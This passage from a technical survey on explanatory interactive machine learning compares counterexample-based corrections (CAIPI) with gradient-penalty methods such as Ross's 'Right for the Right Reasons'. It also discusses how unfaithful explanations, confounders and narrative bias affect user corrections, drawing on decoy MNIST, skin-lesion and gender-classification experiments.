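The two copies differ only in the rejected component, so the classifier's score doesn't respond to that difference.

The effect of a correction depends heavily on how the program changes the rejected component, as a small example shows. Suppose a dataset has two features, $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, and only $\phi_1$ is relevant. It contains a positive training example at $(1,1)$ and a negative one at $(-1,-1)$. The two features have equal values in both examples, so the SVM gives each a weight of 0.5. The user then rejects $\phi_2$ in the positive example, and the program adds one copy of that example, also labeled positive, with a new value for $\phi_2$.

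| $\phi_2$ in the copy | Weight of $\phi_1$ | Weight of $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| no copy added | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| −1 | 1.00 | 0 |

A single copy removes the unwanted weight completely if it gives the feature the value typical of the other class, but has almost no effect if it barely changes the feature. Even a large change does not guarantee that a neural network will stop using the feature, because the network can fit the new copies and still use the feature on other inputs.

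### Penalising reliance on rejected inputs

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, leave the examples alone and change the loss, the quantity that training minimises. They record corrections in a table $A$, where $A_{nd}$ is 1 if input number $d$ should be irrelevant for example $n$ and 0 otherwise. The loss is

$$-\sum_{n}\sum_{k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}+\lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log\hat y_{nk}\Bigr)^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

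Here $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of label $k$ for example $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the true label and 0 for the others. The first sum is the usual penalty for wrong answers. The middle term penalises the squared slope of the log probabilities with respect to each rejected input. The last term keeps the predictor's parameters $\theta_i$ small, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weights of these last two penalties.

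For a two-label classifier with a linear score, the slope in the middle term is $(1-2p)\,w_d$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of one label and $w_d$ is the weight of input $d$. The penalty is therefore $0.64\,w_d^2$ when $p$ is 0.9, but zero when $p$ is 0.5. Active learning tends to select items with $p$ near 0.5, so a correction on such an item has little effect until training makes the classifier more confident about it.

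Ross and colleagues penalized large slopes on irrelevant inputs rather than rewarding large slopes on relevant ones, because the slopes on relevant inputs should often be small far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. They chose a penalty over a strict ban because a person's corrections may be imprecise.

$\lambda_1$ is hard to choose because developers normally pick such settings by checking accuracy on held-back data, which is a poor guide if that data contains the same confounder. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the penalties for wrong answers and wrong reasons are about equal. In their test, being off by a factor of ten did little harm, but a much larger value reduced the predictor to guessing.

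They tested the penalty on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner of each image. The shade of the square indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A small neural network reached 96% test accuracy on the ordinary digits. When trained on the images with squares, it scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. Penalising the network's reliance on the squares brought test accuracy back to its level on the ordinary digits.

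Their other test, the colours task, uses 5 × 5 images that two rules classify equally well. In one class the four corners share a colour and the three top-middle pixels all differ, and in the other class neither is true. Without the penalty, the network always learned the corner rule, but it switched to the top-middle rule when the penalty covered the corners. The switch took corrections on about 1,000 images, or only 50 if every small training batch included some corrected ones, so the same 50 corrections can succeed or fail depending on how the program schedules them.

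The penalty can also help a user who doesn't know which inputs to reject. Ross and colleagues trained a network, then trained another with a penalty on the inputs where the first had its largest slopes, and repeated this several times. An expert could then compare the resulting networks, which made their predictions for different reasons. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already reached the ordinary accuracy without anyone pointing out the squares.

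### Storage, access and training time

| | Counterexamples | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Extra storage | $c$ copies of the input for each rejected component | one mask for each corrected input |
| Access needed | ability to retrain the predictor | a differentiable predictor and control over its loss |
| Explanation shown to the user | from any method | from any method, but the penalty acts on gradients |
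| Main settings | $c$ and the replacement value | $\lambda_1$ |
| Training time on Decoy MNIST | 178 seconds | 492 seconds |

The times come from Friedrich and colleagues, who trained a small image network for 50 passes through the data, which took 96 seconds without corrections. Neither method works with black-box access alone, so someone who can only query a company's predictor can explain its outputs with LIME but can't correct the predictor.

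Teso and colleagues say that penalties lead to shorter training times than counterexamples, especially for larger models. In the timings above, penalties took longer, but the comparison used only one counterexample per image. Each counterexample per image added about 82 seconds, so with five the two methods would take roughly the same time. The version Teso and colleagues had in mind also penalises an explanation that takes less computation, GradCAM, which is a coarse heatmap computed from a network's last convolutional layer. Training with that penalty took 291 seconds, about as long as training with two or three counterexamples per image would.

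Penalising LIME's attributions would be far slower. Ross and colleagues measured 1.54 seconds for one LIME explanation on Decoy MNIST. At that rate, explaining all 60,000 training images once would take more than a day, and the attributions would be out of date as soon as the network changed.

### CAIPI's simulated experiments

Teso and Kersting tested counterexamples on a decoy version of Fashion MNIST (70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes) with the same kind of telltale square. They added 1, 3 or 5 copies of every training image with the square randomised, and compared the results with those from Ross's penalty.

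| | No correction | 1 copy | 3 copies | 5 copies | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 97.8% | 93.8% | 92.2% | 92.4% | 89.8% |
| Test accuracy | 48.2% | 82.1% | 85.1% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

Most of the benefit came from the first copy. Using five copies instead of one added another 3.7 points but tripled the size of the training set. The fall in training accuracy is a good sign, because part of the uncorrected network's score came from the squares.

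This experiment didn't involve any interaction. The program knew where every square was and corrected every training image, which no user would do by hand. The experiment shows that counterexamples can remove a confounder if they cover the whole dataset, but not how many a person would have to provide.

The colours task did use the full loop, with a program simulating the user. The program picked one of the two rules and rejected every highlighted pixel that wasn't part of that rule. CAIPI then recoloured those pixels in every way consistent with the label. The classifiers were SVMs with one feature for each pair of pixels, recording whether the two had the same colour, so 25 pixels gave 300 features.

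Corrections had little effect on a standard SVM, which kept using a mixture of both rules. Its L2 penalty keeps the sum of squared weights small, which tends to spread weight over many features. Corrections had a clear effect on an SVM with an L1 penalty, which limits the sum of absolute weights and sets many of them to zero. Without corrections, this SVM favoured the top-middle rule, which needs fewer features. Corrections moved it towards the corner rule, or helped it learn the top-middle rule faster when the simulated user chose that rule.

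In the two-feature example, the counterexample left the SVM only one way to classify everything correctly. With 300 features there are many ways, and Teso and Kersting conclude that the standard SVM wasn't constrained enough. A user of such a system might give perfect corrections and see almost nothing change.

For text, Teso and Kersting used logistic regression to separate "Atheism" from "Christian" newsgroup posts. A feature-selection program marked about a fifth of the words as relevant, and the simulated user rejected any word LIME listed that was not among them. The explanations of the corrected classifier matched the relevant words better throughout training, both on the queried posts and on test posts. For each post, Teso and Kersting set the length of LIME's list to the true number of relevant words, which made a good match somewhat easier. The measure shows only that the explanations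 moved towards the words the program had chosen, which is weaker evidence than better predictions on new data would be.

All these results assume that the simulated user rejects every irrelevant component listed and no relevant ones. The only people in the study were 17 students who filled in a questionnaire and corrected nothing. Teso and Kersting acknowledge that real corrections may be noisy or incomplete, and suggest giving the counterexamples less weight. They had also warned in 2018 that a barely trained predictor can have arbitrarily bad explanations, and advised hiding explanations for the first few rounds.

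### Six methods on the same data

Friedrich and colleagues compared counterexamples with five methods that change the loss. Four penalise reliance on the rejected region, each using a different explanation, while the fifth, HINT, rewards reliance on the region marked as relevant. The table gives test accuracy on the two decoy datasets and on photographs of skin lesions. The last column shows the gain on Decoy MNIST when the correction covered only half of the square, with the gain from a full correction in brackets.

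| Method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy Fashion MNIST | Skin lesions | Gain from half a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% | |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% | 6.7 (20.0) |
| Penalty on input gradients (Ross) | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% | 19.6 (19.9) |
| Penalty on GradCAM | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% | 9.5 (18.5) |
| Penalty on influence functions (RBR) | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% | 17.2 (20.2) |
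| Penalty on contextual decomposition (CDEP) | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% | 17.9 (18.2) |
| Reward for relevant regions (HINT) | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% | 17.7 (17.7) |

No method was best on every dataset. RBR had the best accuracy on the digits, but it took more than ten times as long to train as the uncorrected network and did worst on the skin lesions. HINT worked on the digits but failed on the clothing.

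Counterexamples did badly when the correction covered only half of the square, because every copy still contained the other half, and its shade gives away the digit. Even a careful user can give an incomplete correction. If snow covers eight patches of a photograph and LIME shows five, a user can reject all five and still leave snow in every counterexample. Counterexamples also needed many more corrected images than Ross's penalty, which overcame the model's reliance on the squares with a few dozen.

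Some of the gains may have little to do with the feedback. When the corrections pointed at random parts of the image, CDEP still gained 17.8 points on Decoy MNIST, nearly as much as with correct ones, while RBR lost 22.1. The results for counterexamples and Ross's penalty changed by 0.3 and 3.3 points, roughly as they should with random feedback. The comparison gives the methods that change the loss an advantage, because Friedrich and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty or reward by the model's accuracy on the clean test set, which a developer with an unknown confounder wouldn't have.

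On Decoy MNIST, training with Ross's penalty on input gradients reduced the share of the confounding square that input gradients highlighted from 23.1% to zero. The share that LIME highlighted fell from 59.8% to 32.1%. A method seems to remove the confounder more thoroughly from the explanation it trains on than from any other, so checking the result with that same explanation makes the correction look more successful than it is.

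In the skin lesion images, coloured patches appear next to some benign lesions. The uncorrected network scored 93.0% when the benign test images had patches and 88.4% when they didn't. After the penalty on GradCAM cut the highlighted share of the patches from 35.2% to 0.9%, the network still scored 92.3% with patches and 88.4% without. The gap shrank only from 4.6 points to 3.9, which suggests that the penalty changed the heatmap much more than the predictor. Friedrich and colleagues, however, take the lower highlighting as proof that the methods are useful even where accuracy doesn't improve.

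A direct test is to change the confounder and measure how much the output changes. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) reports such a measure for several training methods, including one labelled R³ that appears to be Ross's penalty. R³ reduced the average change in output from 497 to 4 on Decoy MNIST, where the squares are the confounder, but increased it from 4,011 to 4,520 on photographs of plants. It also reduced the digit network's sensitivity to the digits themselves from 332 to 8, so part of its effect was to make the network less sensitive to its input in general.

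### Gender classification in photographs

Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, tested both kinds of correction on a naturally occurring confounder. Image classifiers often guess a person's gender from the background or other stereotyped cues. The researchers trained EfficientNet-B0, a standard image network, on 1,830 photographs from the MS COCO collection, each showing one person, with half labelled male and half female.

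The researchers simulated the user with the collection's exact outlines of each person, treating everything outside the outline as irrelevant. In each round the program took five photographs, either ones the network was uncertain about or ones it classified correctly with over 90% confidence. For CAIPI, it made one, three or five copies of each photograph and altered the background in the copies with effects such as inverted colours. The researchers also tested Ross's penalty and a combination of the two methods.

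| | No correction | CAIPI, best accuracy | CAIPI, best focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs chosen | | uncertain | confident and correct |
| Copies per photograph | | 1 | 5 |
| Overlap between explanation and person (0 to 1) | 0.316 | 0.343 | 0.502 |
| Share of the explanation on the background | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy | 74.58% | 75.42% | 66.10% |

The setting that moved the explanations furthest towards the person also lowered accuracy by 8.5 points. Some loss is expected if the test photographs contain the same background cues, since ignoring them removes information that would help on this test. The study has no test set without those cues, so it can't distinguish this harmless loss from real damage to the predictor.

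Only 2 of the 22 corrected settings beat the original accuracy. Satriani and colleagues present CAIPI's gain as a sign that better focus needn't reduce accuracy, but on their stated test set of 257 photographs, the gain would be only about two more classified correctly. The baseline and CAIPI accuracies all fit a test set of 118 instead, on which the gain would be a single photograph. The stated training, validation and test sets also leave 118 photographs unaccounted for.

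The evidence on fairness is also weak. Women made up 53.8% of the misclassified people before correction and 52.0% in the setting with the best focus, which the researchers count as an improvement. But the predictor made more errors overall in that setting. If these shares apply to the same test photographs, misclassified women rose from about 14% to about 18% of all people tested. The errors became slightly more balanced because the predictor got worse for both women and men, and more so for men.

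With three or five copies, CAIPI improved the focus more when it used photographs that the model classified confidently and correctly than when it used ones the model was uncertain about. A confounder that predicts labels well in the training data tends to produce confident, correct predictions, so a program looking for predictions made for the wrong reasons may need to query items that ordinary active learning would skip.

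The changes to the background may also have been too mild, because a kitchen with inverted colours still has the shapes of a kitchen. The outlines include clothing, so the simulated user never objected to a prediction based on a dress or a tie.

### Whether rejecting a wrong reason teaches the right one

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, object that penalizing a model for wrong reasons doesn't necessarily lead it to the right ones, because it can switch to another wrong reason. They add that the two parts of the loss can pull the network's parameters in opposite directions, which slows training or leads it to a poor solution.

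Their alternative asks people to mark a region that is sufficient to justify the label, such as the beak that distinguishes two similar blue birds. Training then alternates between fitting the labels as usual and adjusting an extra layer of the network. The second step uses a copy of the image with everything outside the marked region blanked out, and adjusts the layer so that the features it outputs for the full image resemble those for the marked region alone.

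Tao and Shokri trained the networks on simple drawings, then tested them on new shapes that follow the same rule to check what they had learned. For example, a network trained on foxes with triangular heads and cats with round ones had to tell plain triangles from circles.

| Training drawings | Labels only | Ross's penalty | Tao and Shokri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 foxes and cats | 58.7% | 61.6% | 77.2% |
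| 1,000 foxes and cats | 84.6% | 82.2% | 91.6% |
| 100 triangles pointing up or down | 67.3% | 60.5% | 85.5% |

These figures, averaged over 30 networks, support the objection for small datasets. They don't contradict the recoveries on the decoy datasets, where the training data was large and the model could easily use the real digit or garment once it could no longer use the square. The colours task had only two workable rules, so rejecting one amounted to specifying the other. Rejection is likely to be less effective when many other shortcuts remain.

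Tao and Shokri consider it easier to state the right reason than to list every mistake a predictor might make. Friedrich and colleagues think people can more easily recognise a wrong reason. In an interactive loop, the explanation lists the candidate reasons for a prediction, which makes it easy to reject a wrong one for that prediction. Marking a right reason takes more work. Tao and Shokri quote prices of 1.2 cents for a label and 3.6 cents for drawing a box, so an image with both costs as much as four labels. They report that explanations cut the number of images needed by a factor of between three and ten, so the extra work doesn't always save money.

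Rewarding a model for using the right features doesn't stop it from also using the wrong ones. Tao and Shokri admit that their method can't force a network to use only the marked region, and HINT's reward left a confounder in place on the clothing images. Friedrich and colleagues recommend collecting feedback on both right and wrong reasons. One round of rejection may not be enough. After they penalised their skin-lesion network for using the coloured patches, its heatmaps pointed to the dark corners of the photographs, another possible confounder that they hadn't known about.

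## What happens when the corrected explanation was wrong

The simulated user in the decoy experiments didn't need an explanation to find the squares, but a real user has only the explanation to rely on. If the explanation misdescribes the predictor, she can give a reasonable correction that still fails because it addresses something the predictor doesn't do.

### Following one component through the loop

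The outcome depends on whether the predictor uses a component, whether the explanation lists it, and whether the user thinks it should matter. The table assumes a CAIPI loop. The fourth column is inferred from how CAIPI works, and the last column gives the closest experiment.

| Component | Predictor uses it | Explanation lists it | What follows | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | yes | yes | The user rejects it, and retraining can remove it | Simulated corrections of the decoy squares |
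| Confounder | yes | no | The user can't reject it, so it stays | Simulated corrections of half of each square |
| Irrelevant component | no | yes | The user rejects it, and CAIPI adds near-duplicates to the training data | Simulated corrections pointing away from the square |
| Irrelevant component | no | no | Nothing | |
| Good reason | no | yes | The user approves, and the predictor keeps its real reason | Only the effect on users' beliefs |
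| Good reason | yes | no | The user may think the predictor ignores it, but can't add it | None |

Few experiments put false explanations or noisy corrections into a working interactive learning loop. Teso and colleagues list learning from noisy corrections as an open problem. They expect noise in corrections to matter in more ways than noise in labels, because a correction carries more information.

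### Correcting a fault that isn't there

With 100 copies, LIME ranks "very" above "good" in about a quarter of its runs on "not very good". Suppose a user sees "not" and "very", confirms that the review is negative, and rejects "very". If CAIPI makes three copies per rejected component, it adds texts such as "not good" and "not really good", all labelled negative. The predictor already gives these texts 0.2, the same score as the original. Each copy therefore has the same loss, and the review's contribution to the training loss becomes

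$$\ell(f(x),y)+\sum_{i=1}^{c}\ell(f(\bar x_i),y)=(1+c)\,\ell(f(x),y)$$

where $x$ is the review, $y$ its label, $\bar x_i$ the copies and $\ell$ the loss on one example. With $c=3$, the correction has made one review count four times. It isn't completely worthless, because the copies lack "very" and so make the retrained predictor a little less likely to start using the word. But it has removed nothing, since there was nothing to remove.

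The extra weight matters most early in a session. Suppose the training data contains 20 reviews, and a user rejects two falsely listed words in one of them. With $c=5$, CAIPI adds ten copies of that review, so the review and its copies make up 11 of the 30 examples. If the user also mislabeled the review, all ten copies have the wrong label too.

An attribution with the wrong sign can do more harm. LIME with equal weights gives "good" a small positive attribution in this review, although the word lowers the score. A user might reasonably object that "good" shouldn't count in favour of a negative review. Teso and Kersting mention that corrections could concern a component's sign or rank, but the corrections in their experiments can only mark a component as irrelevant. If the user marked "good" as irrelevant, CAIPI would replace it with something else and keep the label. One possible copy is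 "not very bad", labelled negative, which would teach the predictor something false about a phrase it had handled correctly.

Teso and colleagues argue that a bug shown by an unfaithful explanation may exist only in the explanation, so asking users to correct it is deceptive, uninformative for the learner and wasteful. They report no experiment that tests this. They also accept that some unfaithfulness is inevitable, because a simple explanation leaves things out and an accurate one can take too long to compute.

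Friedrich and colleagues ran the closest test. Their "arbitrary" corrections marked a small rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom edge of every training image, away from both the digit and the telltale square. Counterexamples built from these corrections hardly changed accuracy on the digits. On the clothing images, accuracy was 57%, compared with 58% without corrections and 88% with correct ones.

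Pointless corrections can still do harm. On the clothing images, the penalty based on influence functions cut accuracy from 58% to 21% when given the same arbitrary feedback. Ross's gradient penalty changed accuracy by only 1.4 points, which makes sense because that penalty is already zero if the predictor's slope for the rejected input is zero. These results support the reasoning about wasted corrections, but no explanation prompted the corrections, and nobody ran the interactive loop round by round.

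A user can also get a false alarm after a successful correction, when an explanation still highlights a feature the network no longer relies on. *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting, 2023) compared several explanations of networks trained on Decoy MNIST. A network trained with Ross's penalty was exactly as accurate as one trained on digits without squares, yet LIME still highlighted about a third of the square. Penalising three kinds of explanation at once only reduced this to 27.9%.

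They take the remaining highlights as a sign that the network still relies on wrong reasons, but concede that the explanation methods themselves may be unreliable. The accuracy figures suggest that the highlights are mostly LIME errors, since a network that relied heavily on randomly shaded squares would make more mistakes. Scoring LIME on a network that had never seen a square would help to settle this. A user who trusted LIME would keep rejecting the square, and CAIPI would keep adding copies.

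### Confounders that stay off the list

If the explanation omits a confounder, the user has nothing to reject. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiments, the uncorrected network plainly relied on the decoy squares, but the GradCAM heatmap for their example digit didn't highlight the square, so someone who looked only at that heatmap would have found no fault.

Omitting part of a confounder can be almost as bad. On the clothing images, counterexamples that corrected half of each square raised accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 29.4 when they corrected the full square. Correcting half of each square helped even less on these images than on the digits.

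Held-out data often contains the same confounder, so the user may not see the problem in test accuracy either. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that accuracy can drop sharply, especially for minority groups, when people use the predictor where the confounder is absent.

How much more looking helps depends on why the explanation omitted the confounder. Suppose a classifier relies on snow, but sampling noise means that snow makes the list in only 10% of explanations. The chance that a user misses it in 20 independent queries is

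$$0.9^{20}\approx0.12$$

After 44 queries, the chance of missing snow is below 1%. But if a systematic error always keeps snow off the list, the chance is 100% however many queries are run.

A user usually doesn't know which situation she is in. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the classifier uses snow, and a 30% chance that, if it does, her explanation method always omits it. The table shows the probability she should assign to the classifier using snow after seeing only explanations that omit it, assuming the method never lists snow by mistake.

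| Explanations seen, none with snow | If only noise can hide snow | With a 30% chance of systematic omission |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 11% | 28% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 23% |
| no limit | 0% | 23% |

After the first 20 or so explanations from the same method, she learns very little from further ones. She would learn more from a different kind of check, such as replacing the background and querying the classifier again.

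Likewise, drawing more copies prevents false alarms only when they are due to chance. If LIME weights all copies equally, drawing more of them keeps "very" from reaching the top two by chance. But under the LIME package's default text settings, "very" settles at a larger attribution than "good", so a two-word list includes "very" nearly every time, and drawing more copies makes this more certain.

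Some errors lie between these extremes. The LIME package's replacement colour can hide smooth white snow on every run, but LIME may pick up trampled snow in another photograph. Rerunning the explanation on the same photograph wouldn't help, but a more varied set of photographs might. The 12% figure assumes independent queries, so it is too optimistic if the program keeps choosing similar items.

### Approval for the wrong predictor

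Now suppose the husky classifier relies on snow, but the explanation for a photograph of a wolf in snow highlights its ears and snout. The user approves the label and the explanation. CAIPI treats this as right for the right reasons, so it adds the photograph with its label and makes no counterexamples. The training data now contains one more wolf in snow, which slightly strengthens the confounder the user would have wanted to remove. Approving the explanation may also lead her to end the session early.

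With a method that rewards relevant regions, the same approval could do some good, because training would push the network to use the ears and snout whether or not it had used them before.

Only one link in this chain has direct experimental support. In a questionnaire by Teso and Kersting, students were more likely to believe that a system had learned the right rule when its explanations highlighted the right pixels, even though its predictions were the same.

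### Do explanations reveal a confounder nobody suspects?

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can reveal confounders. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added an artificial signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to one class of the training images.

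To check what each network had learned, they added the signal to images that the network had placed in other classes. They counted a network as relying on the signal if over 85% of those images switched to the signal's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for any of the signals.

They then compared each network's heatmaps with an ideal one that highlighted only the signal. They measured similarity with SSIM, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the scores for images containing the hospital tag. In each cell, the first number is for networks that relied on the tag and the second is for networks that didn't.

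| Explanation method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag in networks that used it, but they also highlighted it, often nearly as strongly, in networks that ignored it. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient came closer to the ideal when the network didn't use the tag. A user who rejected the tag on this evidence could easily be correcting a dependence that didn't exist.

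For images without the tag, the two kinds of network produced fairly different heatmaps, with a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for every method except Guided Backprop. But a user has only one network, so she can't make this comparison, and a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and no method reliably revealed it, even on images that contained it.

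Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before, and only some knew which spurious signals to look for. The table shows the median answers for classifiers that relied on a spurious signal.

| Explanation | Participants not told of the signals | Participants told of the signals |
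|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Participants rejected the faulty classifier only when they knew about the signals and saw TCAV scores, which measure how much a prediction depends on concepts chosen in advance. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations are ineffective against unknown signals. This seems slightly too harsh, because all three kinds of explanation lowered the median from 4 to 3. The explanations made people hesitate, but a correction has to identify the component at fault.

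The study covers only images and didn't include LIME. LIME did much better in the husky experiment, where nearly all the students noticed the snow. But those students saw a photograph in which the snow had caused a visible mistake, and many had mentioned snow before seeing any explanation.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to the way Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. In a test with simple shapes, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal heatmap, when a perfect explanation would score 1. The absolute scores may therefore mean little, but comparing the same method's scores on two kinds of network is safer.

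Cardozo and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell from an explanation alone whether a network relied on a planted signal. For each signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, and held back 30 of each for testing. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the explanations were heatmaps, the second classifier was right 80% of the time if the signal was a small square, 83% if it was a stripe and 72% if it was noise spread over the whole image.

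The explanations therefore contained information about the confounder, often in a form that people can't see. This is encouraging for automatic checks, but the second classifier had learned from thousands of explanations of networks with that same signal. The signal was unknown only to a human looking at the heatmaps, and anyone who could plant it in 100 networks would already know what to look for.

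### Accurate explanations of unrepresentative items

A series of explanations can mislead even if each one is accurate. *ExSum* argues that people use local explanations to form general beliefs. If an explanation of a chest X-ray classifier's output highlights a hospital's watermark, people infer that the classifier probably relies on the watermark in any image that has one. This generalisation is only safe if the explained items are reasonably typical, and active learning doesn't select items for being typical.

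*Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020) calls the resulting distortion narrative bias. Its example has 100 red points, grouped in 25 clusters on a five-by-five grid, and 941 blue points everywhere else. After about ten labelled examples, a support vector machine identifies a few red clusters and predicts blue with high confidence everywhere else. The red clusters it misses are "unknown unknowns", regions where the predictor is wrong but highly confident.

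Active learning usually queries uncertain points, which lie around the edges of the red clusters the predictor has already learned. The predictor soon does well there, so the user sees a run of correct predictions with sensible explanations. Choosing points typical of the data doesn't help in this example, because the red clusters are no denser than their surroundings. A predictor that had learned only five of the clusters and predicted blue everywhere else would be right on 92% of all points but wrong on 80% of the red ones.

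Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, define the bias after $T$ rounds as

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_t(x_t)-R_T$$

where $L_t(x_t)$ is the predictor's loss on the item it asked about in round $t$, and $R_T$ is the latest predictor's expected loss on all data. A negative value means that the queries flatter the predictor. In their experiments, they subtract F1 scores instead of losses, which reverses the sign, so positive values are flattering. Both versions count only wrong labels. Explanations could create the same bias, but it would be harder to measure because most datasets don't include the correct explanations.

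In their results, queries chosen by uncertainty made the predictor look worse than it was on 12 of 15 ordinary datasets, as one would expect from a program that seeks out hard cases. The queries made it look better than it was on all 15 after the researchers planted unknown unknowns by flipping the labels in 10 of 100 clusters and giving those examples 25 times the normal weight. Narrative bias therefore seems to be a serious risk mainly where a predictor has large, costly blind spots, but a user can't tell from the queries whether her predictor has them.

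### Letting the user choose the examples

Popordanoska and colleagues propose explanatory guided learning, in which the program explains the whole predictor and the user looks for its mistakes. One round has four steps:

1. The program trains the predictor on the labelled data.
2. It fits a global explanation, a small set of rules that imitates the predictor on all the data.
3. The user looks through the rules and the items each one covers, and supplies an example that a rule gets wrong.
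4. The program adds that example to the training data and starts again.

HINTER, the main version of the method, takes its rules from a decision tree, usually between 5 and 30 of them. One rule from a hepatitis dataset predicts death for patients between 38.5 and 48.5 years old with an alkaline phosphate level above 73. A doctor could judge that rule without seeing hundreds of individual patients.

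The rules are only a summary, which limits what even a perfect teacher could achieve with them. Let $h$ be the predictor, $h^*$ the correct classifier, and $g$ and $g^*$ their rule summaries. If $L$ is the share of inputs on which two classifiers disagree, then

$$L(h,h^*)\le L(h,g)+L(g,g^*)+L(g^*,h^*)$$

A perfect teacher can keep supplying examples until the two summaries match, which makes the middle term zero. If no summary disagrees with its classifier on more than a share $\rho$ of the inputs, the predictor's remaining error is at most $2\rho$. With $\rho$ at 10%, the predictor could be wrong on up to 20% of inputs, and the summaries would not reveal it.

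On the red and blue points, HINTER had an average F1 score of 0.70 over 100 rounds, compared with 0.52 for uncertainty-based queries. A version in which the user picked examples without seeing any explanation scored 0.47, so to choose useful examples, the user needed to know what the predictor had already learned.

The gains on other data were much smaller. On the 15 datasets with planted unknown unknowns, HINTER had a higher F1 score than uncertainty-based queries on seven, a lower one on five and the same on three. On one of the five, a banknote dataset, HINTER scored 0.77 and uncertainty-based queries scored 0.83.

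Popordanoska and colleagues also report a strongly negative narrative bias for HINTER, −0.69 on the red and blue points, as evidence that it doesn't overstate the predictor's performance. The negative value follows almost automatically from the set-up. The simulated user supplied only mistakes for as long as the rules covered any, so the predictor's score on those examples was close to zero, and the bias was close to the negative of its test score. On most of the datasets, the two numbers are identical apart from the sign. The measure does confirm that the rules led to real mistakes, but it doesn't show that a person reading the rules would judge the predictor accurately.

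All the users were simulated, and they were probably more reliable than people would be. The attentive user chose the worst rule about 90% of the time and the less attentive one 50–80% of the time, but this difference had little effect on the results. When the chosen rule covered a real mistake, even the less attentive user always supplied one with its correct label. A person could misread a rule, or reject a correct prediction because it looked odd.

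Reading 30 rules also takes more effort than checking one prediction, and the program has to fit new rules whenever the predictor changes. Popordanoska and colleagues therefore suggest using both approaches. The program would normally choose items and explain them one by one, and would switch to global explanations at intervals, when the user asks, or when her feedback has little effect on the predictor. The last trigger would also help with wasted corrections. If a user rejects "very" and the retrained predictor scores every review as before, the program could show her that nothing changed instead of waiting for her to reject the word again.

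## Explanations taken from gradients or built into the model

A program with access to a predictor's internals can avoid LIME's sampling error. It can compute gradients or use a predictor whose final calculation is also the explanation. Language models can instead generate written explanations of their outputs. None of these methods needs a surrogate, but each can still misdescribe what the output depends on.

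### Gradients and GradCAM in the loop

Computing an input gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through a network, whereas LIME makes 1,000 queries to explain a photograph. The same network and input give the same gradient on every run, so if a heatmap changes after retraining, the network must have changed.

GradCAM applies the same idea to a network's last convolutional layer. This layer covers the image with a coarse grid and has several channels, each of which responds to a different visual pattern. Let $h^k_{ij}$ be the response of channel $k$ at grid position $(i,j)$, $n$ the number of positions and $y$ the score of the label. The heatmap is

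$$M_{ij}=\max\Bigl(0,\sum_k\alpha_k h^k_{ij}\Bigr),\qquad \alpha_k=\frac1n\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial h^k_{ij}}$$

The program averages each channel's gradients over the grid, multiplies the channel by that average, adds up the weighted channels and sets negative totals to zero. It then stretches the resulting grid to the size of the image.

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, used GradCAM instead of LIME to study a disease of sugar beet. They photographed small leaf discs lying on agar, a nutrient jelly. Some discs came from healthy plants and others from plants they had infected with a fungus. A network trained on hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than a colour photograph, told the two apart with 99% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class). Such high accuracy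 looked suspicious because only about half of the infected discs had visible spots.

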